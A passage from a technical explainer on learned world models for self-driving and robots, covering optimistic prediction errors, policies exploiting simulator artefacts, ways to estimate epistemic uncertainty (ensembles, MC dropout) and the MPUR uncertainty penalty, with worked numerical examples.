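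New data may also come too slowly to correct the model's errors in time. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, describe a vicious cycle in which false rollouts degrade the policy, which then collects uninformative data. Their agent discards rollouts in which several small predictors persistently disagree, and gets a reward for exploring where they disagree. On a motorway in CARLA, an open driving simulator, it drove 502 m on average after 100,000 training steps, compared with 391 m for DreamerV3, the method it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher (3,064 against 2,449) but about equal per metre driven, so the agent got further without clearly driving more safely.

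### Whether the errors lean towards optimism

The errors of driving models probably favor safe outcomes instead of canceling out. Drivers resolve most dangerous situations before they become crashes, so recordings of dangerous situations nearly always end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 accident scenes. Each model received a dashcam image from 0.5 to 2 seconds before the collision and the path the car then took. The models often generated a future without a collision. In such a model, a reckless trajectory can score as well as a cautious one.

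That paper's remedy is to train the model on accident videos and ordinary driving in about equal shares, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. The resulting model predicted collisions more faithfully, and the paper describes its rate of false collisions in routine driving as relatively low.

Accident videos show dangerous scenes but don't systematically cover strange actions in ordinary scenes. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) collected examples of such actions in CARLA, a simulator where crashes do no damage. Its world model learned from 4 million clips of web video, 85,000 from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. In some of the CARLA clips, the car drove with random steering angles and speeds. When the model was trained without the CARLA clips, the scenes it generated could lose their structure if the commanded path left the road.

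Yang and colleagues then used the model to choose between the trajectories of two planners in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes, in each of which one planner succeeded and the other failed. A second network scored the generated videos, and the car followed the trajectory with the higher score. The NAVSIM scores were:

| Method of choosing | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
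| Average of both | 66.8 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Vista's forecasts were less useful than averaging the two planners. ReSim led Vista by 10.5 points even without the simulated clips, which added another 4.4, so most of its lead has other causes. Choosing between two trajectories is also very mild optimisation. Yang and colleagues leave training a policy inside ReSim to future work, so it's unknown how much a search through thousands of actions would exploit the remaining errors.

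Such models are hard to check on hazardous actions because no recording shows what would have happened if the driver had steered differently. Yang and colleagues had people judge the videos of hazardous manoeuvres, but a convincing video can still show the wrong outcome. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), claims about Vista and another model, Drive-WM, are also supported with generated videos of unusual manoeuvres.

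Robots in a laboratory can carry out bad actions, so a model's predictions can be compared directly with what happened. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts failed. The researchers then gave seven world models the first image and the recorded actions, and had them predict the rest of the video. In one case the gripper missed the fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

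The models predicted the robot's own motion much better than its effects on objects. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely predicted motion matched real motion, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the robot arm but only 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. About 20% of the attempts in one robot's training data were failures, which were evidently too few to prevent such errors. A driving model could similarly predict the car's own path correctly but get other drivers' reactions wrong.

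The WorldOracle scores don't distinguish a false success from a false failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) does, using 240 action sequences from four robot policies in a simulator. For the baseline world model, the relation between true success rate $x$ and predicted success rate $y$ was approximately

$$y=0.919x+0.087$$

The model predicts an 18% success rate for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time, and 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It therefore overestimates the worst policies most, mainly by showing failed grasps as completed. DreamTrue's own world model reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost eliminated the bias. None of the four policies in this test had been optimised against the world model, so the test shows optimistic errors but not exploitation. *WoVR* (2026) describes how exploitation can follow when errors accumulate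 over long rollouts and produce false signals of success, which reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to pursue.

### The artefacts in comma's simulator

A policy can also learn from visual flaws in its simulator. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained openpilot's steering in two kinds of simulator. The simpler kind estimates the depth of each point in a recorded image, then redraws the image from a slightly different position. The redrawn images contain flaws that get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded position, so the policy can use them to tell how far the car has strayed from the human driver's path.

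Goff and colleagues found that the policy used these flaws to predict the right action, which they call cheating. Real camera images don't have them, so the cue is missing on the road. This problem is closer to the dashboard light in the causal-confusion example than to an underestimated cost, but a policy that exploits either image flaws or an underestimated cost relies on something that exists only in training.

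Their countermeasure limits how much information can pass from the image-processing network to the part that chooses the action. During training, random noise added to the network's outputs caps the total at roughly 700 bits. With a signal-to-noise ratio SNR, each output can carry at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

bits. At a ratio of 3 that is one bit, so 700 outputs would use up the whole allowance. The hope is that the network uses its limited capacity for lanes and cars, leaving little for faint flaws in the image. The paper gives no results without this limit, so its contribution is unclear.

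The second simulator is a learned world model, trained on up to 400,000 one-minute driving segments. Unlike the policy, it also receives one second of the recorded future. It uses this to generate a path back to where the human driver ended up, along with the corresponding actions. Without this input, the proposed paths don't lead back from a bad position. Because the policy is trained to copy these actions and not to minimise a predicted cost, training doesn't directly favour actions whose cost the model underestimates.

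Both methods worked much better than imitation from recordings alone:

| | Recordings only | Redrawn images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Trajectory error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The driving tests took place in MetaDrive, a separate simulator, so artefacts of the training simulators could not have helped. Both policies trained in simulation also steered customers' cars, but a conventional cruise control handled the speed, so the road results don't show whether the method would work for hard braking.

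When Goff and colleagues commanded a sideways shift of half a metre, the world model generated images that showed a smaller shift. A policy trained on such images could learn to correct too strongly, though the tests showed no obvious sign of this.

### When the errors do little harm

An error matters only if it changes which action comes out best. Adding 0.3 to the predicted cost of every action would leave the choice unchanged. Random errors can also be harmless if they are independent across rollouts. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero-mean reward noise doesn't bias the direction in which training changes the policy, and that its effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. In the example with 100 unfamiliar actions, averaging over 100 rollouts with independent errors would reduce the errors' standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.03, and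 the policy would almost always choose correctly. But a trained network makes much the same error every time it evaluates the same action in the same state, so averaging can't remove it.

Short rollouts leave less room for errors to build up. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) used short rollouts starting from states the agent had visited, and compared the policy's returns in the model with those in the real environment. It found no sign of exploitation, though the agent also kept collecting new data. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough but gave worse policies than shorter ones, and 500 steps were too many for effective learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a theoretical safe horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation can't occur.

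A driving rollout can end before the danger appears. In the opening motorway example, a one-second rollout contains no collision even if the car does nothing, because the gap takes over four seconds to close. *WoVR* avoids the problem in robotics by starting some rollouts just before critical moments, especially moments where the current policy has failed. Driving recordings contain few such starting points.

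Frequent replanning can also help. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little when the controller swung up a two-part pendulum. The paper suggests this was because the controller used a short horizon and searched again at every step. Each new search starts from the true state, which removes accumulated position errors, but it uses the same model. The car approaching the lorry would therefore still calculate at every step that it could wait until 32 m.

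Restricting the policy's actions addresses the cause more directly. *DreamerAD* (2026) trains a driving policy in a world model but explores only physically plausible trajectories, to keep the model from producing false futures. In the worked example, removing all the unfamiliar actions would solve the problem. But if ten remained, the policy would still choose wrongly 95% of the time, so the restriction has to be strict unless the errors are small. A strict restriction, though, could exclude full braking when the car needs it.

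Another approach lets the policy leave familiar states but rewards it for coming back. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it against covariate shift, the difference between the states in the training data and those the policy reaches by itself. Their world model predicts a compressed description of the scene, called a latent state, instead of images. At each step, training compares two probability distributions over latent states:

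$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat s_t\mid o_t,H_{t-1},\hat a_{t-1})\;\big\|\;p(s_t\mid H_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

The first distribution, $q$, comes from the recorded observation $o_t$ and the expert's action $\hat a_{t-1}$, and the second, $p$, is the world model's prediction after the policy's own action $a_{t-1}$. $H_{t-1}$ is the history, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Rollouts last 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds. Reducing the divergence teaches the policy to steer back towards states that the expert visited, where the model also has the most data.

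In one CARLA town, this policy completed 80% of routes without a crash, compared with 30% for a similar policy trained by imitation alone. The imitation policy also lacked the random sampling of latent states, but Popov and colleagues report that adding it helped only slightly. In another test, they forced the steering 30° to one side for 0.3 seconds at a time. The imitation policy hit a guardrail after the second disturbance, while the first policy completed the route.

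Forecasts can also stay reliable when a car acts on them. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) uses a world model learned from recorded traffic to predict which actions are dangerous. The model missed 7% of dangerous actions in the main test and 7.9% in the states the car reached, so there was little sign that the car had drifted towards the model's errors. The car collided in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 1.8% when the forecasts assumed constant velocity, although the difference is based on few collisions. The learned model more clearly improved stopping time after a request, which was 1.8 seconds instead of 3.4.

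Henaff and colleagues trained a policy without rewarding it for staying close to what human drivers had done. When they also left out the uncertainty penalty, the policy never reached the end of the road section.

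## Two kinds of uncertainty and how they are measured

Henaff and colleagues' uncertainty penalty has to respond to epistemic uncertainty, which is due to a lack of data, and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation that the model's inputs don't determine, such as whether another driver will make room. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has little data behind it, her uncertainty about that estimate is epistemic.

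Suppose a car has to merge into dense traffic, and the other driver made room in 700 of 1,000 recordings of similar merges. Nobody can forecast what the next driver will do, but the estimate of 70% has a standard error of only 1.4 percentage points. If the driver had instead made room in 7 of 10 recordings, the estimate would still be 70%, but its standard error would be 14 points. The next driver is equally unpredictable in both cases, and only the epistemic uncertainty differs.

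Only epistemic uncertainty should count against an action, because the predicted cost already accounts for aleatoric uncertainty. A forward model with a random input generates different futures, and in about 30% of them the other driver doesn't make room. Any collisions in those futures raise the average cost of merging. An extra penalty for unpredictability would count the same danger twice and teach the policy to avoid merges that the recordings cover well. Where data are missing, however, the predicted cost itself may be wrong. For example, the outcome of full braking on an empty motorway varies little, but the recordings hardly show it.

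Some planners do penalise aleatoric uncertainty. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, built one that draws a top-down map from camera images and avoids areas where the images are ambiguous, for example because something blocks the view. If a point on the map is drivable with probability $p$, its safety score is

$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H$$

where $H$ is the ambiguity, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for $p=0.5$. The score is 0.95 for $p=0.99$ but only 0.71 for $p=0.9$, and the lowest score along a path counts for the whole path. This is a reasonable way to be careful about road that the car can't see. But such a planner tends to leave its lane to avoid uncertain areas, so Ryu and colleagues added a training term that keeps it near the lane centre.

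### Splitting the variance

Suppose several models each forecast a car's position as a probability distribution. Pick one model $\theta$ at random, then draw a position $y$ from its forecast. The law of total variance splits the variance of $y$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[y\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb E_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[y\mid\theta]\big)$$

The first term is the variance of the models' means. It measures their disagreement and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The second term is the mean of their variances, which serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. For three models, the numbers could be:

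| Means (m) | Variance of each forecast (m²) | Variance of the means | Mean of the variances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0, 30.2, 29.8 | 4 | 0.03 | 4 | 4.03 |
| 22, 30, 38 | 4 | 42.7 | 4 | 46.7 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 46.7 | 0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

In the second row, the means differ from their average of 30 m by 8, 0 and 8 m, so their variance is (64 + 0 + 64) / 3 = 42.7. The total can also be calculated directly. Positions drawn from the first model have an average squared distance from 30 m of 64 + 4 = 68. For the other two models the figures are 4 and 68, and the total is the average of all three, 46.7.

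The last two rows have the same total variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6.8 m, so a penalty on the total would treat them alike. But in the first of these rows the models disagree about where the car will be, with means of 22, 30 and 38 m, while in the last row they all predict a wide range of positions.

In the forward model of Henaff and colleagues, $\theta$ stands for a random pattern of switched-off network units. Every pattern gets the same random input, so the predictions differ only because of the patterns. If each pattern had its own random input, the model could predict that a neighbouring car changes lane under one pattern and stays in its lane under another, and this difference would look like disagreement between models. The resulting error could be large, because the I-80 recordings contain many sudden accelerations, lane changes and merges. The first term strictly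 requires an average over many random inputs for each pattern, which Henaff and colleagues approximate with a single draw.

### Ensembles

An ensemble measures disagreement between separately trained networks. Developers train $K$ networks on the same recordings, starting each from different random weights. They then give each network the same state and action and calculate the variance of the predictions.

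The small braking network from the extrapolation example shows why this can work, because its weight $c$ keeps whatever value it started with. Three such networks could predict these decelerations in m/s²:

| Pedal position | $c=0$ | $c=-1$ | $c=-2$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.20 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 10.70 | 3.70 | −3.30 | 32.7 |

The networks agree within the range of the recordings and disagree more the further the pedal goes beyond it.

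Disagreement should also be low in scenes that are unpredictable but familiar. A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome. If 70% of drivers make room (1) and the rest don't (0), all the networks will predict a value near 0.7 once they have enough examples. Their prediction errors stay large, with a mean squared error of at least 0.21. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for rewarding exploration where networks disagree, since an agent rewarded for prediction errors could keep returning to pure noise.

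Five full-size networks need about five times the training computation and memory of one, and five passes per prediction. Liu and colleagues reduce this cost by keeping a single world model and training several small networks beside it. Each predicts a compressed description of the next observation from the current state and action, and their uncertainty measure is

$$u(s_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert f_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar f(s_t,a_t)\big\rVert^2$$

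where $\bar f$ is the average prediction. Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ would turn the 42.7 in the position example into 64, a constant factor that the weight of a penalty can absorb. A greater concern is that the small networks may not fail in the same places as the world model.

### Dropout

Dropout gets its estimate from a single network. During training, it switches off each unit at random with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, which was originally meant to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the trained network makes predictions. The network processes the same input $T$ times, each time with a new random pattern of missing units. The average of the outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ is the forecast, and its variance is

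$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2$$

The last two terms are the variance of the outputs, which estimates the epistemic part. The constant $1/\tau$ is the noise term and is the same for every input, so it can't represent a merge being less predictable than an empty road. The forward model of Henaff and colleagues can represent this difference through its random input.

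Training takes no more computation than it does for any other network with dropout. The $T$ passes can run in parallel if the hardware has spare capacity, but they still require computation. A 20-step rollout with ten patterns per step needs 200 passes instead of 20. Dropout is still a low-computation basis for a penalty that training has to calculate repeatedly.

Gal and Ghahramani also gave a theoretical justification. A Bayesian forecast averages over all possible network weights, using a probability distribution based on the data, called the posterior. The posterior is too complicated to calculate for a large network. They showed that training with dropout approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of networks that dropout produces and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, usually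 set up so that its forecasts become less certain farther from the data.

Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the data, the network's forecasts were implausible with or without dropout, but with dropout they also had a wide spread. The spread was narrower with tanh units than with ReLUs, so Gal and Ghahramani plotted eight standard deviations instead of two for the tanh network to make it visible.

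### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that dropout covers only a finite set of models. In their example with ten weights, switching weights on and off gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ versions. None was the true model, so dropout gave the truth a probability of zero. The finite number alone is a weak objection, since an ensemble of five networks covers only five models. A more serious problem is that all 1,024 versions share one set of trained weights and differ only in which weights are zeroed. Their spread therefore depends partly on this construction, regardless of how much the data leave uncertain.

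Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the whole dataset doesn't change the dropout distribution. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but the problem is real, because the distribution's spread would be the same whether the recordings contained every manoeuvre once or a thousand times.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the spread for a very simple network, which adds up $K$ equal weights and switches off each with probability $r$. If the training examples have an average value of $\bar y$, the variance of the trained network's output is

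$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}$$

For $K=500$ and $\bar y=10$, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5, so a developer can quadruple the reported uncertainty by changing only the dropout rate. The formula does not include the number of examples or their scatter. When Verdoja and Kyrki raised the standard deviation of the data from 1 to 10, the measured variance at a dropout rate of 0.2 rose only from 0.058 to 0.076.

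The variance also grows with the square of the output. A network of this kind that forecasts a position of 60 m has four times the variance of one that forecasts 30 m, even if their data are equally good. Additional layers after the last dropout layer can reduce this effect. But a larger network's variance can also fall to zero. In one experiment on noisy data with a constant average, training set the network's weights to zero and left the average in a constant that dropout didn't affect.

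Developers therefore have to tune the dropout rate, and the best value varies. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) found that a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, but poorly on the much larger ImageNet, where it used 0.05. In the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), the estimates also changed with the length of training and the size of the network.

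### Tests where the data run out

A penalty can work with an arbitrary scale as long as the spread is larger for unfamiliar inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this on artificial data in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle, and compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network, which used a sampling method practical for small networks.

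The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread from dropout stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional test, the researchers withheld all points inside a circle. The dropout network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance was no higher there than outside.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the spread did widen where data were missing. The spread was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods when they trained the networks without dropout. These results favour ensembles, although an ensemble requires training several networks. The tests used small networks and artificial data, and the researchers say that more experiments are needed before rejecting dropout. The carbon dioxide example shows that dropout's spread can widen away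 from the data.

Results on small curves may not carry over to traffic. De Vita and colleagues found that robust imitative planning was no better at detecting unfamiliar scenes with five models than with one, so an ensemble doesn't guarantee a useful warning.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Models with the same training data and design can make the same errors. With weight decay, the three braking networks would all end up with $c$ near zero and predict that full braking slows the car at 10.7 m/s², which is more than the tyres can achieve. The variance of their predictions would be close to zero, so a penalty based on it would not discourage a plan that relies on braking this hard.

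Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows how much disagreement can depend on training. For linear models with more weights than training examples, the variance across an ensemble at input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\lVert P x\rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights, and $Px$ is the part of the input that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The variance is zero if the training inputs cover $x$ and positive if they don't, as a penalty requires. But doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance even if the data stay the same. The ensemble can therefore identify unfamiliar inputs, but the size of its variance is arbitrary. Experiments with 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

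Young also constructed a problem in which the disagreement disappears. A hidden fact with two equally likely values determines the outcome of an unfamiliar action in 90% of cases, and it can't be inferred from familiar actions. In driving, the hidden fact could be whether the road is slippery, if the recordings contain only very gentle braking. Young trained eight small networks across many simulated versions of the problem, so that each could learn to forecast 50%, the best forecast without knowing the fact.

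As the networks converged on 50%, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a unit of information), while the true epistemic uncertainty remained at 0.368 nats. Anyone relying on the decomposition would conclude that the outcome was almost purely random, although a single observation of the unfamiliar action would remove about 60% of the epistemic uncertainty. Young considers the linear example closer to an ordinary ensemble trained once on one dataset, so the complete collapse shows what can happen in an extreme case.

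Larger networks may not solve the problem. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which the estimates can collapse as models grow. This is a concern for world models, which are much larger than the networks in most of these tests.

### The dispute over separating the two kinds

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty both as the first term of the decomposition and as the part that more data would remove. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) that popular definitions directly contradict each other. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the confusion in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) to the use of two words for more than two quantities. For example, "aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the recorded outcomes, the uncertainty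 that would remain after unlimited data, or the average uncertainty of the current models.

These can differ a lot. The models with means of 22, 30 and 38 m each have a variance of 4, but more data might lead all of them to the same mean with a variance of 10. The current average of 4 would then be an underestimate of the remaining uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that such estimates can be far off even in simple problems where the calculations are exact. They also find that the information-theoretic version of the first term works better than total uncertainty for choosing which examples to label next, so a poor estimate can still be useful.

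Their alternative starts from the decision and its loss, a number for how bad each outcome would be. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss possible with the current forecasts. If the loss is the squared error of a position forecast, this is the variance. If only a collision matters, the uncertainty depends on the car's plan. Suppose the three forecasts with means of 22, 30 and 38 m are for the rear of the leader, and the car behind plans to stop with its front at 15 m. If the forecasts are normally distributed, the chance of a collision is below 0.03% under every model, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If the car plans to stop at 26 m, the chance is 98%, 2% or almost zero, depending on the model. The variance of the means is 42.7 m² for both plans.

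How much uncertainty new data would remove also depends on how one collects them. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the expected reduction from $m$ new examples as

$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h_n-\mathbb E_\pi[h_{n+m}]$$

where $h_n$ is the uncertainty after $n$ examples and $\pi$ is the method of collection. More motorway recordings and hard braking on a test track are different choices of $\pi$.

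Young uses a noise-free version of the hidden-fact problem to prove that the two common definitions can't both hold. The first term of the decomposition counts all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of familiar data reduces it. One could reply that "reducible" only means reducible by some kind of data, but Young answers that one then has to say which kind. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires different data to remove.

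The difference matters for rare actions. Suppose the informative action in the hidden-fact problem, such as a hard stop, occurs once in a million recorded moments. Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 780,000 independent moments. At ten moments per second, that is almost 22 hours of driving, and it would take longer in practice because successive moments are similar. Ten deliberate hard stops would leave less than 2% of the uncertainty.

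## Penalising uncertainty while training the policy

A developer who has only recordings can't add those ten hard stops, but can train the policy to avoid actions whose outcomes the forward model can't reliably predict. MPUR (Model-Predictive Policy with Uncertainty Regularization), a 2019 method by Henaff and colleagues, does this by adding the model's epistemic uncertainty to the cost function that training minimises.

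In 2017 Kahn and colleagues had already used uncertainty estimates to choose among a fixed set of actions for a flying drone, and Depeweg and colleagues later trained policies with an uncertainty penalty on problems with few variables. Other methods simulated the future with several versions of a model and averaged the predicted costs, but averaging alone doesn't penalise disagreement between the versions. MPUR calculates its penalty from whole predicted traffic scenes at every step of a rollout.

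### The recordings and the costs

Cameras on a 30-storey building filmed a six-lane stretch of Interstate 80 with an on-ramp, near San Francisco. The recordings last 45 minutes, in three segments that range from light traffic to peak congestion. They contain 5,596 car trajectories with about two million steps. Henaff and colleagues used 80% of the trajectories for training, 10% for validation and the remaining 560 or so for testing.

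Each state consists of a picture and a vector of four numbers giving the car's position and velocity. The picture measures 117 by 24 pixels, with the car at its centre and separate colour channels for the lane markings, the neighbouring cars and the car itself. Both the forward model and the policy receive the last 20 states, or two seconds of traffic. *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the picture covers an area of 72.2 by 14.8 m. The picture therefore extends about 36 m ahead of the car, a distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds at 25 m/s.

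The driving cost is

$$C=C_{\text{proximity}}+0.2\,C_{\text{lane}}$$

The proximity cost comes from a mask, a grid of weights that are highest at the car and fall to zero at the safety distance. Multiplying the mask by the channel for neighbouring cars and taking the largest value gives the cost. The lane cost uses a mask the size of the car and the channel for lane markings. Sobal and colleagues write out their version of the safety distance, in metres, for a car of length $l$ at speed $v$:

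$$d=1.5\,\big(\max(10,v)+l\big)+1$$

A point straight ahead, at a distance $r$ from the car's centre, has a weight of $(d-r)/(d-l/2)$, ignoring an exponent that sets how steeply the weight rises. For a 5 m car at 10 m/s, $d$ is 23.5 m and a point 15 m ahead has a weight of 0.40. At 20 m/s, $d$ is 38.5 m and the same point has a weight of 0.65.

A policy can lower this cost by driving slowly, because the safety distance shrinks at lower speeds. Henaff and colleagues found that some policies slowed down too much and sped up only when another car came close. They therefore blocked the gradient from the cost into the car's predicted position and speed, so that the policy learns only from the predicted pictures. Sobal and colleagues consider the missing gradient a weakness of the method, because the car's position also contains useful information.

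### How the effect of an action can leak

Separate networks encode the past states, the action and a latent variable $z_t$. The forward model adds the three encodings and decodes the sum into the next picture and vector. The latent variable is a random input that lets the model predict different futures from the same past and action. It should represent whatever those two don't determine, such as whether a neighbouring car changes lanes.

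During training, another network sees the actual next state and proposes a distribution $q$ for the latent variable, called the posterior. The loss for one step is

$$\lVert s_{t+1}-f(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s_{1:t},s_{t+1})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the posterior close to the prior $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution. When the model forecasts traffic, the next state is unknown, so $z_t$ has to come from the prior.

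The difficulty is that the next state also shows what the car itself did. When the car steers left, everything else in the picture moves right, as Canziani explains in his lecture notes. The posterior network can encode this movement in the latent variable, so the forward model hardly needs the action to predict the next state.

A simplified model shows why training may not prevent this. Let $a$ be the shift of the picture that the steering causes, and let $z$ be the shift that the posterior network has read from the next picture. The forward model could predict

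$$\text{shift}=k\,a+(1-k)\,z$$

While the model trains, $a$ and $z$ are equal, so every value of $k$ fits perfectly. When the policy trains, $z$ comes from the prior, averages zero and is independent of the steering. With $k=0.2$, steering that should shift the picture by 0.3 m shifts it by only 0.06 m on average. A policy trained in this model would learn the wrong response to its own steering. The second term of the loss penalises sending information through $z$ and so favours $k=1$, but in practice this penalty was not enough.

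On their project page, Henaff and colleagues show a direct test in which they gave the forward model latent variables inferred from one recording and actions from another. The car in the predicted pictures appeared to turn as it had in the first recording, so the latent variables had determined the turn.

Their remedy is z-dropout. With a fixed probability, training ignores the posterior and draws $z_t$ from the prior:

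$$z_t\sim\begin{cases}p(z) & \text{with probability } p_u\\ q(z\mid s_{1:t},s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the simplified model, a random $z$ now causes an error of $(1-k)(z-a)$ on some examples, and only $k=1$ removes it, so the forward model has to learn the effect of steering from the action. In the remaining examples, the latent variable can still carry information about other drivers' choices.

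The appendix of the 2019 paper compares policies trained with latent variables from the two sources:

| Forward model | Latent variable during policy training | Mean distance (m) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With z-dropout | From the prior | 168.2 | 72.1% |
| Without | From the prior | 157.4 | 63.6% |
| With z-dropout | From the posterior | 126.1 | 30.8% |
| Without | From the posterior | 86.0 | 19.2% |

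Latent variables from the posterior reproduce the recorded manoeuvre step after step, whatever the policy does. Draws from the prior are independent at each step, and Henaff and colleagues suggest that the false effects of these draws partly cancel out. Z-dropout helps in both cases, but the posterior still isn't safe to use when training the policy.

Comma's world model also responded too weakly in the sideways-shift test, even when the response was averaged over 1,500 rollouts. Goff and colleagues give the model the recorded future as an input, which might weaken the action's effect in a similar way.

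### The penalty

Training starts from a recorded sequence of states, lets the policy act in the forward model for $T$ steps, and minimises

$$\min_\psi\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big]$$

with latent variables from the prior and $\lambda=0.5$. To calculate $U$, the forward model makes the same prediction with $K$ different dropout patterns $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$. The variance across the patterns, summed over all $d$ outputs, is the uncertainty:

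$$U(\hat s_{t+1})=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_k\big(f_{\theta_k}(s_{1:t},a_t,z_t)_j\big)$$

If three patterns give one pixel the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and produce identical values for everything else, $U$ is 0.06. A real prediction has 8,424 picture values and four numbers for position and velocity. The training script that the researchers released, *train_MPUR.py*, uses ten patterns. All of them receive the same latent variable, so the variance leaves out, at least approximately, the unpredictability of other drivers.

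The raw value of $U$ depends on how far ahead the model is predicting. Henaff and colleagues therefore run the model on the training data and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the uncertainty at each rollout length $i$. The penalty uses

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{U-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

For $U=7$, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 1.5, and multiplying it by $\lambda=0.5$ gives a penalty of 0.75. For $U=3$ the fraction is negative, so the penalty is set to 0. This cut-off means that the policy gets no extra benefit from situations more familiar than the average recording.

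A penalty of 0.75 is large because the predicted proximity cost lies between 0 and 1. Uncertainty two standard deviations above the mean adds as much to the total as the worst possible proximity. In the example with 100 unfamiliar actions, the one with the lowest predicted cost had a predicted cost of 0.25 and a true cost of 1.0. Adding 0.75 raises its predicted cost to 1.0, so the policy chooses the familiar action at 0.8. But the same penalty would also make the policy reject an unfamiliar action whose true cost is 0.25.

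The normalisation also addresses part of the criticism of dropout. If a different dropout rate multiplies every variance by four, then $U$, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ all become four times as large, so the penalty doesn't change. But normalisation can't correct an estimate that fails to rise where data are missing, as happened in the tests of Djupskås and colleagues.

Every operation in $U$ is differentiable, so the policy can learn which change of action would reduce it. In the braking example with three networks, the variance above 30% braking is

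$$\tfrac23\,(x-3)^2$$

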